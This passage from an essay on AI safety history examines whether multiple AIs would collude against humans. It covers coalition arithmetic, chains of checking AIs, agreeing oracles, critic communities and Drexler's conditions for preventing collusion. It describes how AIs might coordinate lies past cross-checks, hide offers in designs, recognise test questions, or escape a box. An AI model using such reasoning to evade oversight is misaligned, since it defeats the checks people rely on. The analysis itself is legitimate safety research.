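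Humans could try to deter the pact by resisting it. If their resistance would destroy c units, each AI ends up with (100 − c)/2, which is more than 45 only if c is less than 10. Humans are therefore safe if they can destroy more than they own. The threshold is the same for a single AI that holds 90 units and wants both paperclips and staples, because it ends up with 100 − c, which is more than 90 only if c is less than 10. Yudkowsky made this point without the arithmetic when he asked why humans who somehow acquired a serious threat against both AIs could not hold the same threat over one.

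The two cases match because the calculation treats the AIs as a unit. Two separate AIs also give humans the chance to side with one against the other.

### Why wouldn't one AI side with the humans?

Suppose that each AI has 45 units of resources and the humans have 10, that allies add their resources together, and that the side with more resources always wins. Any two parties can then defeat the third. The two AIs beat the humans by 90 to 10, and the humans and either AI beat the other AI by 55 to 45. The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised an index of power that counts how often each party turns a losing alliance into a winning one. Here it gives all three parties the same score of one third, even though the humans have far fewer resources.

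The mixed alliance has more to gain. Two AIs that rob the humans gain 10 units between them, while an AI and the humans who together rob the other AI gain 25, finishing with 80 units after the costs of the war. The humans could offer the staple AI 60 of these and keep 20, which would leave both better off than under the pact. The paperclip AI could then offer the staple AI 65 of the 100 units the two AIs would hold after robbing the humans, and keep 35. The humans could respond by approaching the paperclip AI, and so on. However the 100 units are divided, some pair could do better by making a different deal. The arithmetic doesn't make the AIs natural partners, so on these assumptions Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a further premise, that AIs find it easier to make deals with each other than with humans.

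The assumptions matter a good deal, though. Humans tip the balance only when the AIs are nearly equal. If the paperclip AI had 52 units and the staple AI 38, the staple AI and the humans would lose by 48 to 52. If humans held 10 units of resources but only one unit of fighting strength, the AIs would have to be within one unit of each other for humans to tip the balance. The example also assumes that the stronger side always wins, however small its advantage. Table 5 compares this rule with one under which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' squared strengths, so a side three times as strong has odds of nine to one.

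Table 5. Expected units that each alliance has to share

| Alliance | Strength | Stronger side always wins | Odds go with the square of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AIs against humans | 90 to 10 | 100 | 98.8 |
| One AI and humans against the other AI | 55 to 45 | 80 | 47.9 |

Under the second rule, the staple AI can expect 49.4 units from a pact with the paperclip AI. An alliance with the humans is worth only 47.9 in total, so the humans couldn't match the offer even if they kept nothing for themselves. The AIs would prefer each other because the humans are weak, even if they were no better at dealing with each other than with humans. The letter's argument is therefore stronger if people have very little power left, or if a small advantage in strength makes victory only slightly more likely.

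### Can humans join the coalition?

The coalition objection came up in 2022 in a discussion on LessWrong. One participant argued that AIs with unrelated goals have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans, so long as humans have some power. To an AI, he said, humanity is one more party with different goals, and an alliance of humans and one AI is a priori as likely as an alliance of AIs. He also expected some of the AIs to partly share human aims. Those AIs would have a reason to side with one another and with people, while the rest would be allied only for convenience. He compared the two camps to the Allies and the Axis. Another participant doubted the comparison because the Soviet Union did so much to win the war in Europe. Others pointed out that AIs that partly shared human aims might still kill everyone and then build a future that people would have liked slightly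 better.

Yudkowsky replied that AIs don't need similar goals to cooperate, because they gain from a deal unless their goals are almost exactly opposed. They do need to predict how a partner reasons, and in particular whether it will keep its side of the bargain. He thought superintelligent AIs could model each other well enough for this but humans could not model them, which would keep humans out of the coalition. He added that if people did understand the AIs that well, they wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several, because they could bargain with one, or build one they knew would cooperate.

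This supplies the premise missing from the coalition arithmetic, but it sets a high standard for making a deal. People trade with strangers whose thoughts they can't read by asking for deposits, exchanging goods in stages, or hiring a third party to hold the money. An AI could hand over control of a power station before people released the next shipment of chips. People might know enough about an AI to risk such an exchange but not enough to trust it with everything, so the last part of Yudkowsky's reply reaches its conclusion too quickly. However, staged exchange works only while people still hold something that the AI wants and can't take.

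In political science's standard model of war, fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is normally some division that both would prefer. When they fight anyway, the usual explanations are that they disagreed about who would win or couldn't trust each other to keep an agreement. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to AI and argues that both problems would be especially likely between AIs and humans. People would find it hard to measure what an AI can do and to interpret how it works, and the two sides would analyse the same information differently. Promises are harder to trust when one side is growing stronger. An AI that promises today to leave humans their 10 units may be strong enough next year to take them without losing anything, and both sides know this.

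Some of these problems would also arise between AIs. Two systems from different companies may not know each other's strength, and one neural network cannot automatically read another. If one AI is improving faster, the slower one has the same reason humans do to distrust its promises about the future. AIs might overcome these problems by reading each other's source code or by merging into a jointly built successor. How much of Yudkowsky's premise holds depends largely on whether they could.

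People can also affect the outcome by changing what an AI stands to gain. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman describe an AI in a box that estimates that, if it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. It can instead cooperate and receive a reward. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and being shut down is worth nothing to it, the reward has to exceed 80% of the universe. But if 1% of the universe would give it 90% of the satisfaction it could ever have, a guaranteed 1% is better than the gamble, and people could easily give it that much.

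Shulman (2010) developed the same idea in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, a report on the drives that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described, such as the drive to acquire resources. Shulman argued that an AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, has less motive for conflict than a very powerful one. Its choice depends on how much it expects from cooperation compared with successful aggression and with failure. He suggested building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and committing credibly to reward cooperation well enough that aggression offers little more.

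An AI of this kind would also be reluctant to join a pact against humans. If 45 units give it nearly everything it wants, 5 more are hardly worth a risk. Yudkowsky's paperclip and staple AIs always want more, and the argument in his letter relies on this. He could fairly answer that anyone who can limit how much an AI wants already has considerable control over its goals, and that this control would be just as useful with a single AI.

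### Copies and superorganisms

Other writers before 2015 gave reasons to think that digital minds would be unusually good at cooperating. Several began with uploads, or emulations, which are software copies of human brains. In a 2009 message to the successor of the Extropians list, titled *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, Kaj Sotala noted that most discussion and fiction treated a society of uploads as a society of individuals, and he doubted that this was realistic in the long term. Yudkowsky had similarly complained in 2003 that people draw a sharp line between groups and individuals because human minds can't merge.

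Shulman gave a more detailed argument in 2010. He spoke at Oxford that January on *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and his paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) works out the case of emulations. It defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He expected competition to favour such groups. A superorganism can save a worker's state when the worker is most alert, run a copy for one short task, then delete it and start a fresh one. Emulations that care about their own survival would object to this. If competition pushes wages down to the cost of running the hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity lets a superorganism outbid these individuals for computers.

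The same method makes loyalty easier to establish. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives. Its makers can put copies through staged situations and psychological tests, keep the version that passes, and delete each copy after a limited time, before experience changes its values. Shulman thought that copies with identical, stable motives could solve collective action problems without binding laws. They would also be hard to deter. He imagined a first strike that destroys the enemy but brings retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace its dead members with new copies as it rebuilt its hardware. In the bargain above, human resistance protects people only by destroying things the AIs value, and a superorganism would not regard most of its casualties as losses.

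All this concerns cooperation among copies, but the paperclip AI and the staple AI are not copies of each other. Shulman dealt separately with groups that distrust one another. He imagined two states, each run by a different superorganism, that sign a treaty against dangerous technology and enforce it with joint teams containing copies from both. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and everyone can inspect what the team sees. Each member has its own way to alert the outside world to a violation. Messages are public and kept short to leave no room for codes. The two states regularly reset the inspectors to a saved version, so that an inspector can't carry home military secrets. Shulman thought that many superorganisms could use such methods to join into a global singleton.

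This is a treaty of the kind Yudkowsky expected, with a mechanism to enforce it, but it does not obviously exclude people. An emulation of a trusted human could serve on the team and report in terms that people understand. Shulman recommended selecting and testing early emulations for benevolence, in the hope that a later singleton would preserve more human influence. He also thought the same powers of inspection could uphold a liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny. Whether people gain or lose depends on whether they have a reliable representative when the parties draw up the treaty.

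In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treated the paper as a supporting argument for the Singularity Institute's expectation that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. It does support that expectation, but it starts from economic competition among human-like minds and doesn't need an AI that improves itself overnight. Because the institute published it, however, the paper is not independent confirmation of Yudkowsky's view.

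Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) extended the comparison to AI in general. He drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1965 why large groups of selfish people fail to achieve goals they all share. Each member's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, and each benefits whether or not they contribute, so each leaves the work to the others. Minds with no self-interest and a common goal would not have this problem and would not need to police one another. Digital minds might also understand each other better. People misunderstand each other when they attach different concepts to the same words, which copies of one mind would rarely do. Digital minds could also share a skill by copying the part of the mind that contains it.

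Sotala also estimated how large such a group could become. In 2012 the volunteer computing project Folding@home had 290,000 active machines and a total speed of around 10¹⁵ operations a second. The largest networks of hijacked computers in the studies he cited had about 350,000 machines. If personal computers became a hundred times faster, a network that size could perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough to run about 12,000 copies of a mind that needed 10¹³. The 10¹³ figure is a guess, and Sotala reported estimates for uploads that are at least 100,000 times higher. If those estimates are right, the network couldn't run even one upload.

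The advantages Sotala described depend to varying degrees on minds being easy to understand and modify, as he acknowledged, and the strongest again apply to copies or to minds with a shared goal. This gives designers a reason not to use two copies of one system to check each other, but a much weaker reason not to use two systems with different origins and aims. Sotala also did not assume that all digital minds would end up on one side. In his conclusion, he imagined coalitions that keep each other in check until something breaks the balance.

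### How long could several superintelligences last?

Bostrom reached a similar view of such balances in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He took multipolar futures, in which several superintelligent powers compete, seriously enough to give them a chapter, but he doubted that they would last. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative essay on the long-term future, calls this kind of future polytheism and notes that until recently most discussion of AI assumed a singleton instead. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described two ways in which many powers could still become one.

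Even if no system dominates when superintelligence first arrives, a second technological transition might later give one system a decisive advantage over the rest. In the coalition example, this happens when the paperclip AI grows from 45 units to 52. The humans' support is then of no use to its rival, and the paperclip AI no longer needs a pact with that rival. People who had relied on the balance between the AIs would lose their protection even if the AIs never colluded.

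The other is unification by treaty. The powers of a multipolar world would have good reason to collaborate, since they could avoid wars and arms races and agree on how to use the resources of space. Bostrom presented these as benefits, and the same benefits lead Yudkowsky's two AIs to divide the solar system. If each superintelligence faithfully serves a government or a company, a treaty among them is also a treaty among people, though people without a powerful AI of their own might do badly. But Yudkowsky's AIs represent only themselves, and a treaty that ended their rivalry would also end any chance for humans to play one against the other.

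## What the worry did to safety proposals before 2015

Between 2007 and 2014, several writers proposed using more than one AI to make a superintelligence safe. Collusion could defeat any of these schemes, but the writers mostly discussed other weaknesses. Kaj Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviewed many of the proposals in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013), a technical report from MIRI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. The journal version (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), which appeared online in December 2014, is a good guide to how people in the field regarded such schemes at the time.

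### Armstrong's chain of AIs

Stuart Armstrong's 2007 paper *Chaining God* proposed a way for people to trust a superintelligence they could not understand. People would first build an AI slightly more capable than themselves, which they could still understand and check. That AI would check one slightly more capable than itself, and so on up to an AI far beyond human understanding, which Armstrong called the GodAI. He summarised the paper for the SL4 list in March 2008 (Armstrong 2008).

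The GodAI would predict what would happen if the world adopted a particular moral system, and people would decide whether the result was acceptable. Armstrong thought this suited people because they are bad at predicting the consequences of such choices but good at judging them. In a seminar abstract, he wrote that his approach reduced the hard problem of friendliness to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

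Suppose there are 20 AIs in the chain and the twelfth falsely vouches for the thirteenth. The AIs below the twelfth can't examine the thirteenth themselves because it is too far above them. The eleventh can examine the twelfth and may notice the lie. But if the eleventh misses the lie or joins in, people no longer have any reliable information about the top of the chain. The colluding AIs could also change the GodAI's forecasts on their way down, so that people would approve a moral system whose real consequences would horrify them.

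Every check in a chain has to work, so each added check makes failure more likely, unlike in Drexler's bridge, where each extra cable makes a collapse less likely. If each of 20 checks has a 99% chance of being honest and accurate, and they fail independently, the whole chain is sound only about 82% of the time.

Armstrong knew that a chain could fail without anyone noticing. *AGI Chaining*, a LessWrong wiki page by Alex_Altair, lists the cases Armstrong considered. If an AI says that it or another AI is untrustworthy, people should collect diagnostic information and start again. They should also start again if the chain passes its checks but behaves badly. If the AIs can prevent people from shutting them down, people can only try to negotiate. And if the chain "breaks invisibly", humanity is probably doomed. Collusion is one way this could happen, since every AI in the chain would keep reporting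 that all was well. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Armstrong also admitted that communication along the chain might break down and that an AI might misjudge a smarter one, though neither failure requires the AIs to collude.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's own objection did not depend on collusion either. They thought the chain replaced the problem of building one safe AI with a possibly harder one involving many. They also doubted that a trustworthy first AI would necessarily be easier to build than a trustworthy superintelligence. This doubt seems too pessimistic, since people can test and study a system near their own level much more thoroughly than one far above it. The harder part is that every AI in the chain has to judge one that is better at hiding things than it is.

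### Three oracles that agree

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles, which only answer questions, as safer than AIs that act freely, but warns that an oracle could still manipulate people or make them dependent on it. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom suggested giving the same problem to several different kinds of AGI and treating inconsistent answers as a possible sign of deception. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested using several oracles with somewhat different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all of them agreed. He thought this would slightly reduce the risk of manipulation.

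Suppose people ask three oracles which of ten reactor designs is the safest. The right answer is design 7, but all three choose design 4. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If each oracle is independently wrong one time in ten and is equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong designs, all three will pick the same wrong one about once in 81,000 questions. If the questions were yes-or-no, they would agree on the wrong answer once in a thousand. Comparing answers is therefore more informative when there are many possible answers.

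The oracles might agree on design 4 because of a shared error. For example, all three may have learned from the same faulty study of how its steel ages. Giving the oracles different information helps if at least one of them has not seen the study or has better measurements. Different code helps if the mistake comes from the method of calculation, but three different programs can draw the same wrong conclusion from the same bad data. The programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote separately also shared mistakes that nobody expected.

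A shared goal could lead the oracles to the same answer. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine an oracle that slants its answers to get more computing power, which it wants so that it can answer questions more accurately. If design 4 would supply the most electricity to data centres, each such oracle might recommend it without any contact with the others. Using different code for each oracle does not help if they all end up with the same goal. Oracles with different information might disagree about which design serves that goal best, but nobody could count on this. Different goals would help more, though perhaps not enough. Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that extra resources are useful for almost any goal, so oracles with quite different goals could all want more electricity.

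Finally, the oracles could want different things and still coordinate on a lie by predicting one another. A lie reaches people only if all three oracles tell it, so each has to guess what the other two will say. Suppose an oracle caught lying alone loses nine times as much as it would gain from a successful lie. Lying is then worthwhile only if the oracle is more than 90% sure that both others will tell the same lie, which means being about 95% sure of each. With ten oracles, it would have to be about 99% sure of each of the other nine.

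This kind of prediction is harder when the oracles have different code, or when they have different information and don't know what the others have learned. An oracle that doesn't know what evidence the others have can't tell which false answers they would find easy to defend. But a superintelligence might be able to account for small differences in code. Identical copies with identical information could predict one another with near certainty, and using more of them would hardly change this.

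Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also suggested mixing in questions whose answers people already know. This is a good way to measure shared error, but oracles that want to deceive people can answer truthfully whenever they recognise a test. Honest mistakes can also make the oracles disagree. If each oracle is independently wrong one time in ten, at least one of the three will be wrong on 27% of questions, and people who see so many false alarms may stop treating disagreement as a sign of deception.

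Sotala and Yampolskiy did not mention joint deception when they described the proposal to compare answers. They wrote the survey before *Superintelligence* came out and did not have time to take the book properly into account.

### Communities of AIs

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, recommended building a community of AIs with roughly equal power and similar ethics, so that if one started to go "off the rails", the others could correct it. Goertzel and Pitt were working on OpenCog, an open-source project to develop AGI. They doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They took the idea of a community from a 2009 talk by Omohundro.

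Goertzel and Pitt discussed the danger of a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself too quickly for anyone outside to stop it. If one member of a group of AIs did this while its ethics changed, the others would be too weak to respond. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a rogue member would have trouble taking over the others' resources before they mounted an "immune response". They did not discuss what would happen if the members colluded against people.

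An immune response, like the vote among Waser's four AIs, protects whatever most of the community believes, whether or not it is right. Goertzel and Pitt similarly wrote that computer networks such as BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, and Bitcoin, a digital currency, stay healthy only while most of their members behave as the designers intended. They thought any one individual would have very little chance of gaining enough computing power to subvert a large network, but this is reassuring only if members don't combine to subvert it.

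Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the AIs to be able to inspect each other's minds. This would be easiest with a system like Cyc, which stores knowledge as explicit logical statements in a standard vocabulary, but most AGI researchers doubted that such a system could become very intelligent. OpenCog stored some knowledge as logic and some in a form closer to a neural network. Its designers had planned, but not yet built, a mechanism called Psynese to translate one AI's thoughts into terms another could understand. Goertzel and Pitt expected mutual understanding to keep the community ethical, but it could equally help AIs with harmful aims confirm that they could rely on one another.

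J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI* (2007), thought there would be many kinds of AGI and that those with good morals would keep the dangerous ones in check. He also thought competition among them would favour honesty and enlightened self-interest.

### Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict

Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed Hall's proposal, Goertzel and Pitt's community and Armstrong's chain under the heading of "AGI enforcement". They saw an advantage in a community of equals, because no member would have to control an AI much more intelligent than itself. A worldwide network of mildly superintelligent AIs might detect and stop a takeoff. But Sotala and Yampolskiy thought mutual policing would work only if most of the AIs had values compatible with human ones. It would not help if most of them had flawed programming, and the designers would also have to make sure that the AIs did not "unite against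 humans".

They discussed this danger at greatest length when replying to writers who expected competition to make AIs moral. They argued that reciprocity is a good strategy between parties of similar power, but gives the strong little reason to treat the weak well. An even better strategy, they said, is to appear cooperative and act selfishly whenever one can get away with it. They cited psychological research in which people who felt powerful cared less about others and tended to see them as objects to manipulate. AIs of similar power might therefore cooperate with each other and still exploit humans together. An AI would also lose its incentive to let others inspect it once they needed it more than it needed them.

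This is close to the argument of Yudkowsky's 2003 letter, but it uses human behaviour as evidence, whereas he emphasised the differences between AIs and humans. Studies of powerful people show that beings shaped by evolution often exploit the weak. They provide less evidence about an AI whose designers chose its goals, although an AI that learned from human behaviour might have learned to do the same.

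Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that enforcement proposals were not really independent, because they depended on designers first giving AIs the right motives. They found the most promising medium-term approaches to be regulation, human enhancement, confinement, oracles and AIs whose motives made them easier to control. For the long term, they favoured AIs that learn human values and AIs with human-like minds. Neither list included a system of AIs checking one another.

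This undervalues what a community could add. If most AIs turn out well and their faults are independent, those with good values will nearly always be in the majority. The community can then be much safer than a single AI, even if nobody has become better at giving AIs good values. A design mistake they all shared would remove this advantage, as with Drexler's spares.

### Russell and Norvig on Yudkowsky

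Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the field's standard textbook. Its third edition (2010) briefly summarises a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky described AI as both a promise and a danger for the world. According to Russell and Norvig, he thought designers should build in friendliness from the start, while recognising that their designs might be flawed and that the AI would change over time. Russell and Norvig presented the challenge as one of "mechanism design", in which designers had to create a way for AI systems to evolve "under a system of checks and balances" and give them goals that would stay friendly as they changed.

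Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the result the designer wants. For example, auction rules can make honest bidding profitable. To a reader who knew this, Russell and Norvig seemed to attribute to Yudkowsky the approach he had rejected in his letter to Drexler.

A LessWrong reader pointed this out and asked whether he or Russell and Norvig had misread Yudkowsky. Another reader thought they had avoided technical precision because the book was for beginners. The first reader was not convinced, since an earlier chapter of the textbook spends five pages explaining mechanism design. He concluded that Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or quietly disagreed with him. If they disagreed, he tended to take their side, because he thought Yudkowsky had dismissed systems of several agents too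 quickly. He preferred a system of this kind that included both humans and machines.

He was probably right about Yudkowsky's position. In the same year as the textbook, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) summarized Friendly AI themselves in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, citing the same 2008 paper. They wrote that the aim was to find an AI that prefers to be friendly, rather than to add a conscience that restrains an AI against its wishes. They suggested that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, and that a friendly AI would similarly refuse to change its goals for the worse. This matches what Russell and Norvig said about stable goals but does not involve checks and balances between AIs.

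Their wording might also refer to checks that people place on a single AI as it develops. Either way, students who first read about Friendly AI in this passage would not have learned that the idea's best-known advocate expected AIs to make deals with each other. The argument about collusion had not become part of the standard account of his views.

### Collusion or a runaway AI?

Someone might focus on making a single AI trustworthy because they expect several AIs to collude, or because they expect one AI to get so far ahead that the others can't check it. Collusion matters most when several AIs have similar power, because an AI that is far ahead doesn't need partners. Yudkowsky believed in both dangers, so he had a reason to distrust a system of several AIs no matter how fast AI progressed.

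A runaway AI is more prominent than collusion between AIs in the written arguments. When Yudkowsky and colleagues explained the Singularity Institute's work in 2010, they argued that an AI able to do AI research might become superintelligent before people could develop adequate safety measures. They therefore wanted AIs whose benevolent motives would survive self-improvement. They did not mention collusion. Goertzel and Pitt, who were much more favourable to communities of AIs, also treated a hard takeoff as the main weakness of their proposal.

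Sotala and Yampolskiy also thought work on safe design should come first when they considered Hanson's proposal to rely on law, along with other plans for fitting AIs into human society. They argued that such plans would work only if AI advanced gradually, and that people would still need safe AIs to enforce the rules, but that a sufficiently safe design might lead to a good outcome even in a hard takeoff. Their argument would hold even if AIs never colluded.

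The two expectations also lead to different research. People who fear collusion can study how to prevent it, for instance by finding out how different two oracles must be before they stop predicting each other. If one AI is going to leave all the others behind, this research is of little use, and there is little to work on except that AI. The expectation of a hard takeoff therefore explains the decision to concentrate on a single AI better than the fear of collusion alone does.

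The fear of collusion discouraged some work on AI safety. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that concerns about collusion were fairly common among the small group of people most interested in controlling AI, and had led people to dismiss "many otherwise-promising approaches". Drexler quoted the remark in 2022 while arguing with Yudkowsky about whether designers could prevent collusion. Christiano knew the people involved, so his account deserves some weight, but in the passage Drexler quoted he doesn't name the approaches or say when people dismissed them. People often reject an idea in conversation without writing down why, so published work from before 2015 may understate how often fear of collusion was the reason.

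## The case that designers can prevent collusion

Drexler published his reply to the fear of collusion in 2019, sixteen years after Yudkowsky wrote to him about paperclips and staples. The reply, "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", takes up about three pages of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He posted an expanded version on LessWrong in 2022 as "Applying superintelligence without collusion", and restated the argument for a wider audience in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025).

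Drexler says the idea is much older. He recalls a conversation around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish it, and he regrets any confusion the delay may have caused. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) mentioned that Minsky had chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write up their discussions of AI safety. Both accounts are Drexler's own recollections, given about thirty years later. If they are accurate, he had an answer to Yudkowsky's letter more than a decade before receiving it, but others in the debate could not read that answer because he had not published it.

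Drexler supposes that any of the AIs might deceive people if it could, and asks how people can arrange a group of them so that the group's answers are still trustworthy. He assumes that developers can build systems that answer questions at a superintelligent level, and that developers control what information reaches each system during training and use. Several of his safeguards consist of withholding information from a system, so they fail if developers lose this control.

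### Who proposes, who criticises and who decides

Drexler treats superintelligence as a quality of work that many separate systems can supply, and thinks it is a mistake to picture it as a single being. In the 2025 essay he divides a large project into four jobs. If a city wanted a new water treatment plant, for example, several AI models would compete to design it and to criticise the designs. People would choose among the designs, with advice from AIs competing to identify problems. Specialised AI agents would then build the plant in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Other AIs would monitor spending, progress and compliance with regulations, and report to people, who could revise the plan as work proceeded.

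The people choosing a design may know much less than their advisers, but they don't have to find the best design themselves. They need at least one adviser to point out a serious flaw in a way they can check. This is easy if a pipe is too narrow for the planned flow, and much harder if the fault is a slow change in the groundwater that nobody could measure for twenty years.

Drexler, who calls this arrangement the open agency model, wrote in 2023 that it describes roles and not the systems that fill them, so a single very capable model could in principle do every job. This matters because critics have suspected him of relying on weak AIs. According to an objection attributed to Nate Soares of MIRI, if designers split intelligence into separate services, either none of the services is capable enough to matter, or one is so capable that people face the whole problem of making it safe. Drexler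 replied that his argument about collusion doesn't assume any limit on intelligence. However, if one model does every job, the proposers and their critics are copies of each other, and the designer loses much of the protection that Drexler's other safeguards offer.

### Six conditions

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that make it harder.

Table 6. Drexler's conditions

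| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails unless all join |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Any two participants can communicate | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions, observable actions | A single decision, limited observation |
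| Shared knowledge | Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Participants don't share knowledge of facts that matter to their strategy |

The 2019 report had only five pairs, and Drexler added communication in 2022. He also became slightly more cautious, writing that any one critic "might" disrupt deceptive collusion, where in 2019 he had written "could".

More participants give collusion more chances to fail, because any of them may defect. One LessWrong reader objected that dictators consider larger groups more dangerous. According to *The Dictator's Handbook*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, they keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that designers can deliberately make AIs different from one another. A coup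 also succeeds if enough of the circle joins it, but a plot to get a dangerous design approved can fail if one critic reports the flaw and people listen.

The rule for combining the critics' verdicts matters as much as their number. If eleven critics decide by majority vote, six can collude to approve a bad design, whereas all eleven have to collude if a single objection is enough to stop it. But, as with the oracles, honest mistakes then cause false alarms. Twenty independent critics that each wrongly object to 1% of good designs would together stop about 18% of them.

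Systems with the same history and goals can collude more easily because they may find the same lie worth telling and expect one another to tell it. Drexler wants critics whose training differs from the proposers' and whose goals oppose theirs. Adam Jermyn, who commented on the 2022 post, pointed out that the most powerful language models are all trained on a large share of everything ever written. He also guessed that one large model would outperform a combination of smaller, more varied ones, in which case diversity would reduce quality.

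Limits on communication prevent AIs from bargaining. Drexler recommends a sparse network in which each component exchanges information only with the few others its job requires. He adds that components do not need a shared clock and would find it harder to act at the same moment without one. Jermyn doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models deployed over the internet. Even in a closed system, the finished design is a message from the proposer to the critic. GPT-4 could sometimes hide a secret from an equally capable overseer, so a much more capable proposer might hide an offer in a design. The critic would still have to notice the offer and have a reason to accept it.

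Participants who interact repeatedly can reward leniency and punish betrayal, as in Nash's comment on the prisoner's dilemma. Drexler would give each problem to a fixed model that has no memory of earlier problems, so a critic that passes a flaw in one problem can't be rewarded for it in a later one. In 2023 he described lasting memory and communication between models as strictly optional. Developers can leave them out, but companies have a reason to include memory, because an assistant that remembers a customer's earlier projects is more useful.

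The last condition concerns what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone else knows, and so on. If a critic doesn't know how many other critics will see a design, what they have learned, or whether the design is a test, it has little basis for betting that the others will all stay silent. Another reader made a similar point about training. A model that receives a question without any context can't tell whether a wrong answer will cause its developers to alter it.

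Drexler accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent system might infer a great deal from very little, including the existence of other superintelligent systems. But he argues that it would also infer that some of them are unlike it and have the job of catching liars, and would conclude that deception was risky. This is reassuring only if the critics really are different and would report deception. If they are more alike than their designers believe, a clever enough proposer might also discover the similarity.

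### How much do numbers help?

Suppose a group of AIs considers telling people a lie that works only if all of them tell it, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the probability that all n of them tell the lie is 0.95ⁿ, which falls from about 90% for two AIs to 36% for twenty and 0.6% for a hundred. But if they all reason in the same way and always reach the same decision, the probability is 95% no matter how many there are.

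Real groups would probably fall somewhere between these cases. Table 7 includes an intermediate case with a 10% chance that all the AIs share a reason that makes them certain to collude. If they don't share such a reason, they decide independently.

Table 7. Chance that every participant joins in a lie

| Participants | All decide independently | All decide alike | 10% chance of a shared reason |
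|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% | 11% |

In the last column, adding participants cannot bring the risk below 10%, just as extra cables cannot protect a bridge from an earthquake. Copies also limit the benefit of adding participants. If a hundred critics are made up of twenty copies of each of five models, and copies always decide alike, there are only five independent decisions, and the chance that all the critics collude is 77%.

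The calculation also assumes that people act on what a defector tells them. If they believe only half of the true reports, the chance that collusion among twenty independent critics succeeds rises from 36% to 60%, since some defectors would be disbelieved. A defector that can point to a visible flaw is therefore much more useful than one that can only make an accusation.

The fixed 5% chance of defecting is artificial too, since AIs deciding whether to collude would take the odds into account. One LessWrong reader thought that being caught lying would be a kind of death for a model, because people would stop using it. If the loss is nine times the gain, as in the example of the three oracles, joining is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others join is above 90%. If an AI expects each of the others to defect 5% of the time, that chance is just over 90% with three participants and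 about 86% with four, so with four it does better to tell the truth. The others can do the same calculation, which makes them more likely to defect.

But expectations can also favour collusion. If each of a hundred AIs is certain that the other ninety-nine will lie, each does best by lying, so the expectation proves correct. Universal honesty and universal lying are both stable in this example. Adding more AIs makes honesty more likely if they are unsure of one another, but has very little effect if they are certain what the others will do.

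### Copies of the same system

Jermyn worried mainly that copies of one model would have no reason to betray each other if each regarded the others' choices as tied to its own. Developers might avoid this if they could build an AI that treated its copies as strangers, but he knew of no way to build one. He thought copies were reasonably likely to collude.

Drexler agreed in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that copies of an AI need careful handling. Copies give the same answer to the same input, so if one is deceptive, they all are. They might also give different answers that support one another's deceptions. He wrote that designers should therefore treat any number of copies as a single source of information for some purposes.

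He thought some safeguards would still work. Copies that can't communicate can't base a plan on something only one has learned. Auditors can also save a system's state, rerun it from that point with different inputs, and compare the results. Suppose a model recommends a drug and its copy approves. The auditors could restart the copy a thousand times, with the trial data slightly altered or with a known poison in place of the drug. To succeed, a deceptive copy would have to tell the genuine case from the thousand variations. That is hard, but it is similar to the problem of hidden test questions for oracles, and a superintelligent copy might be good at it.

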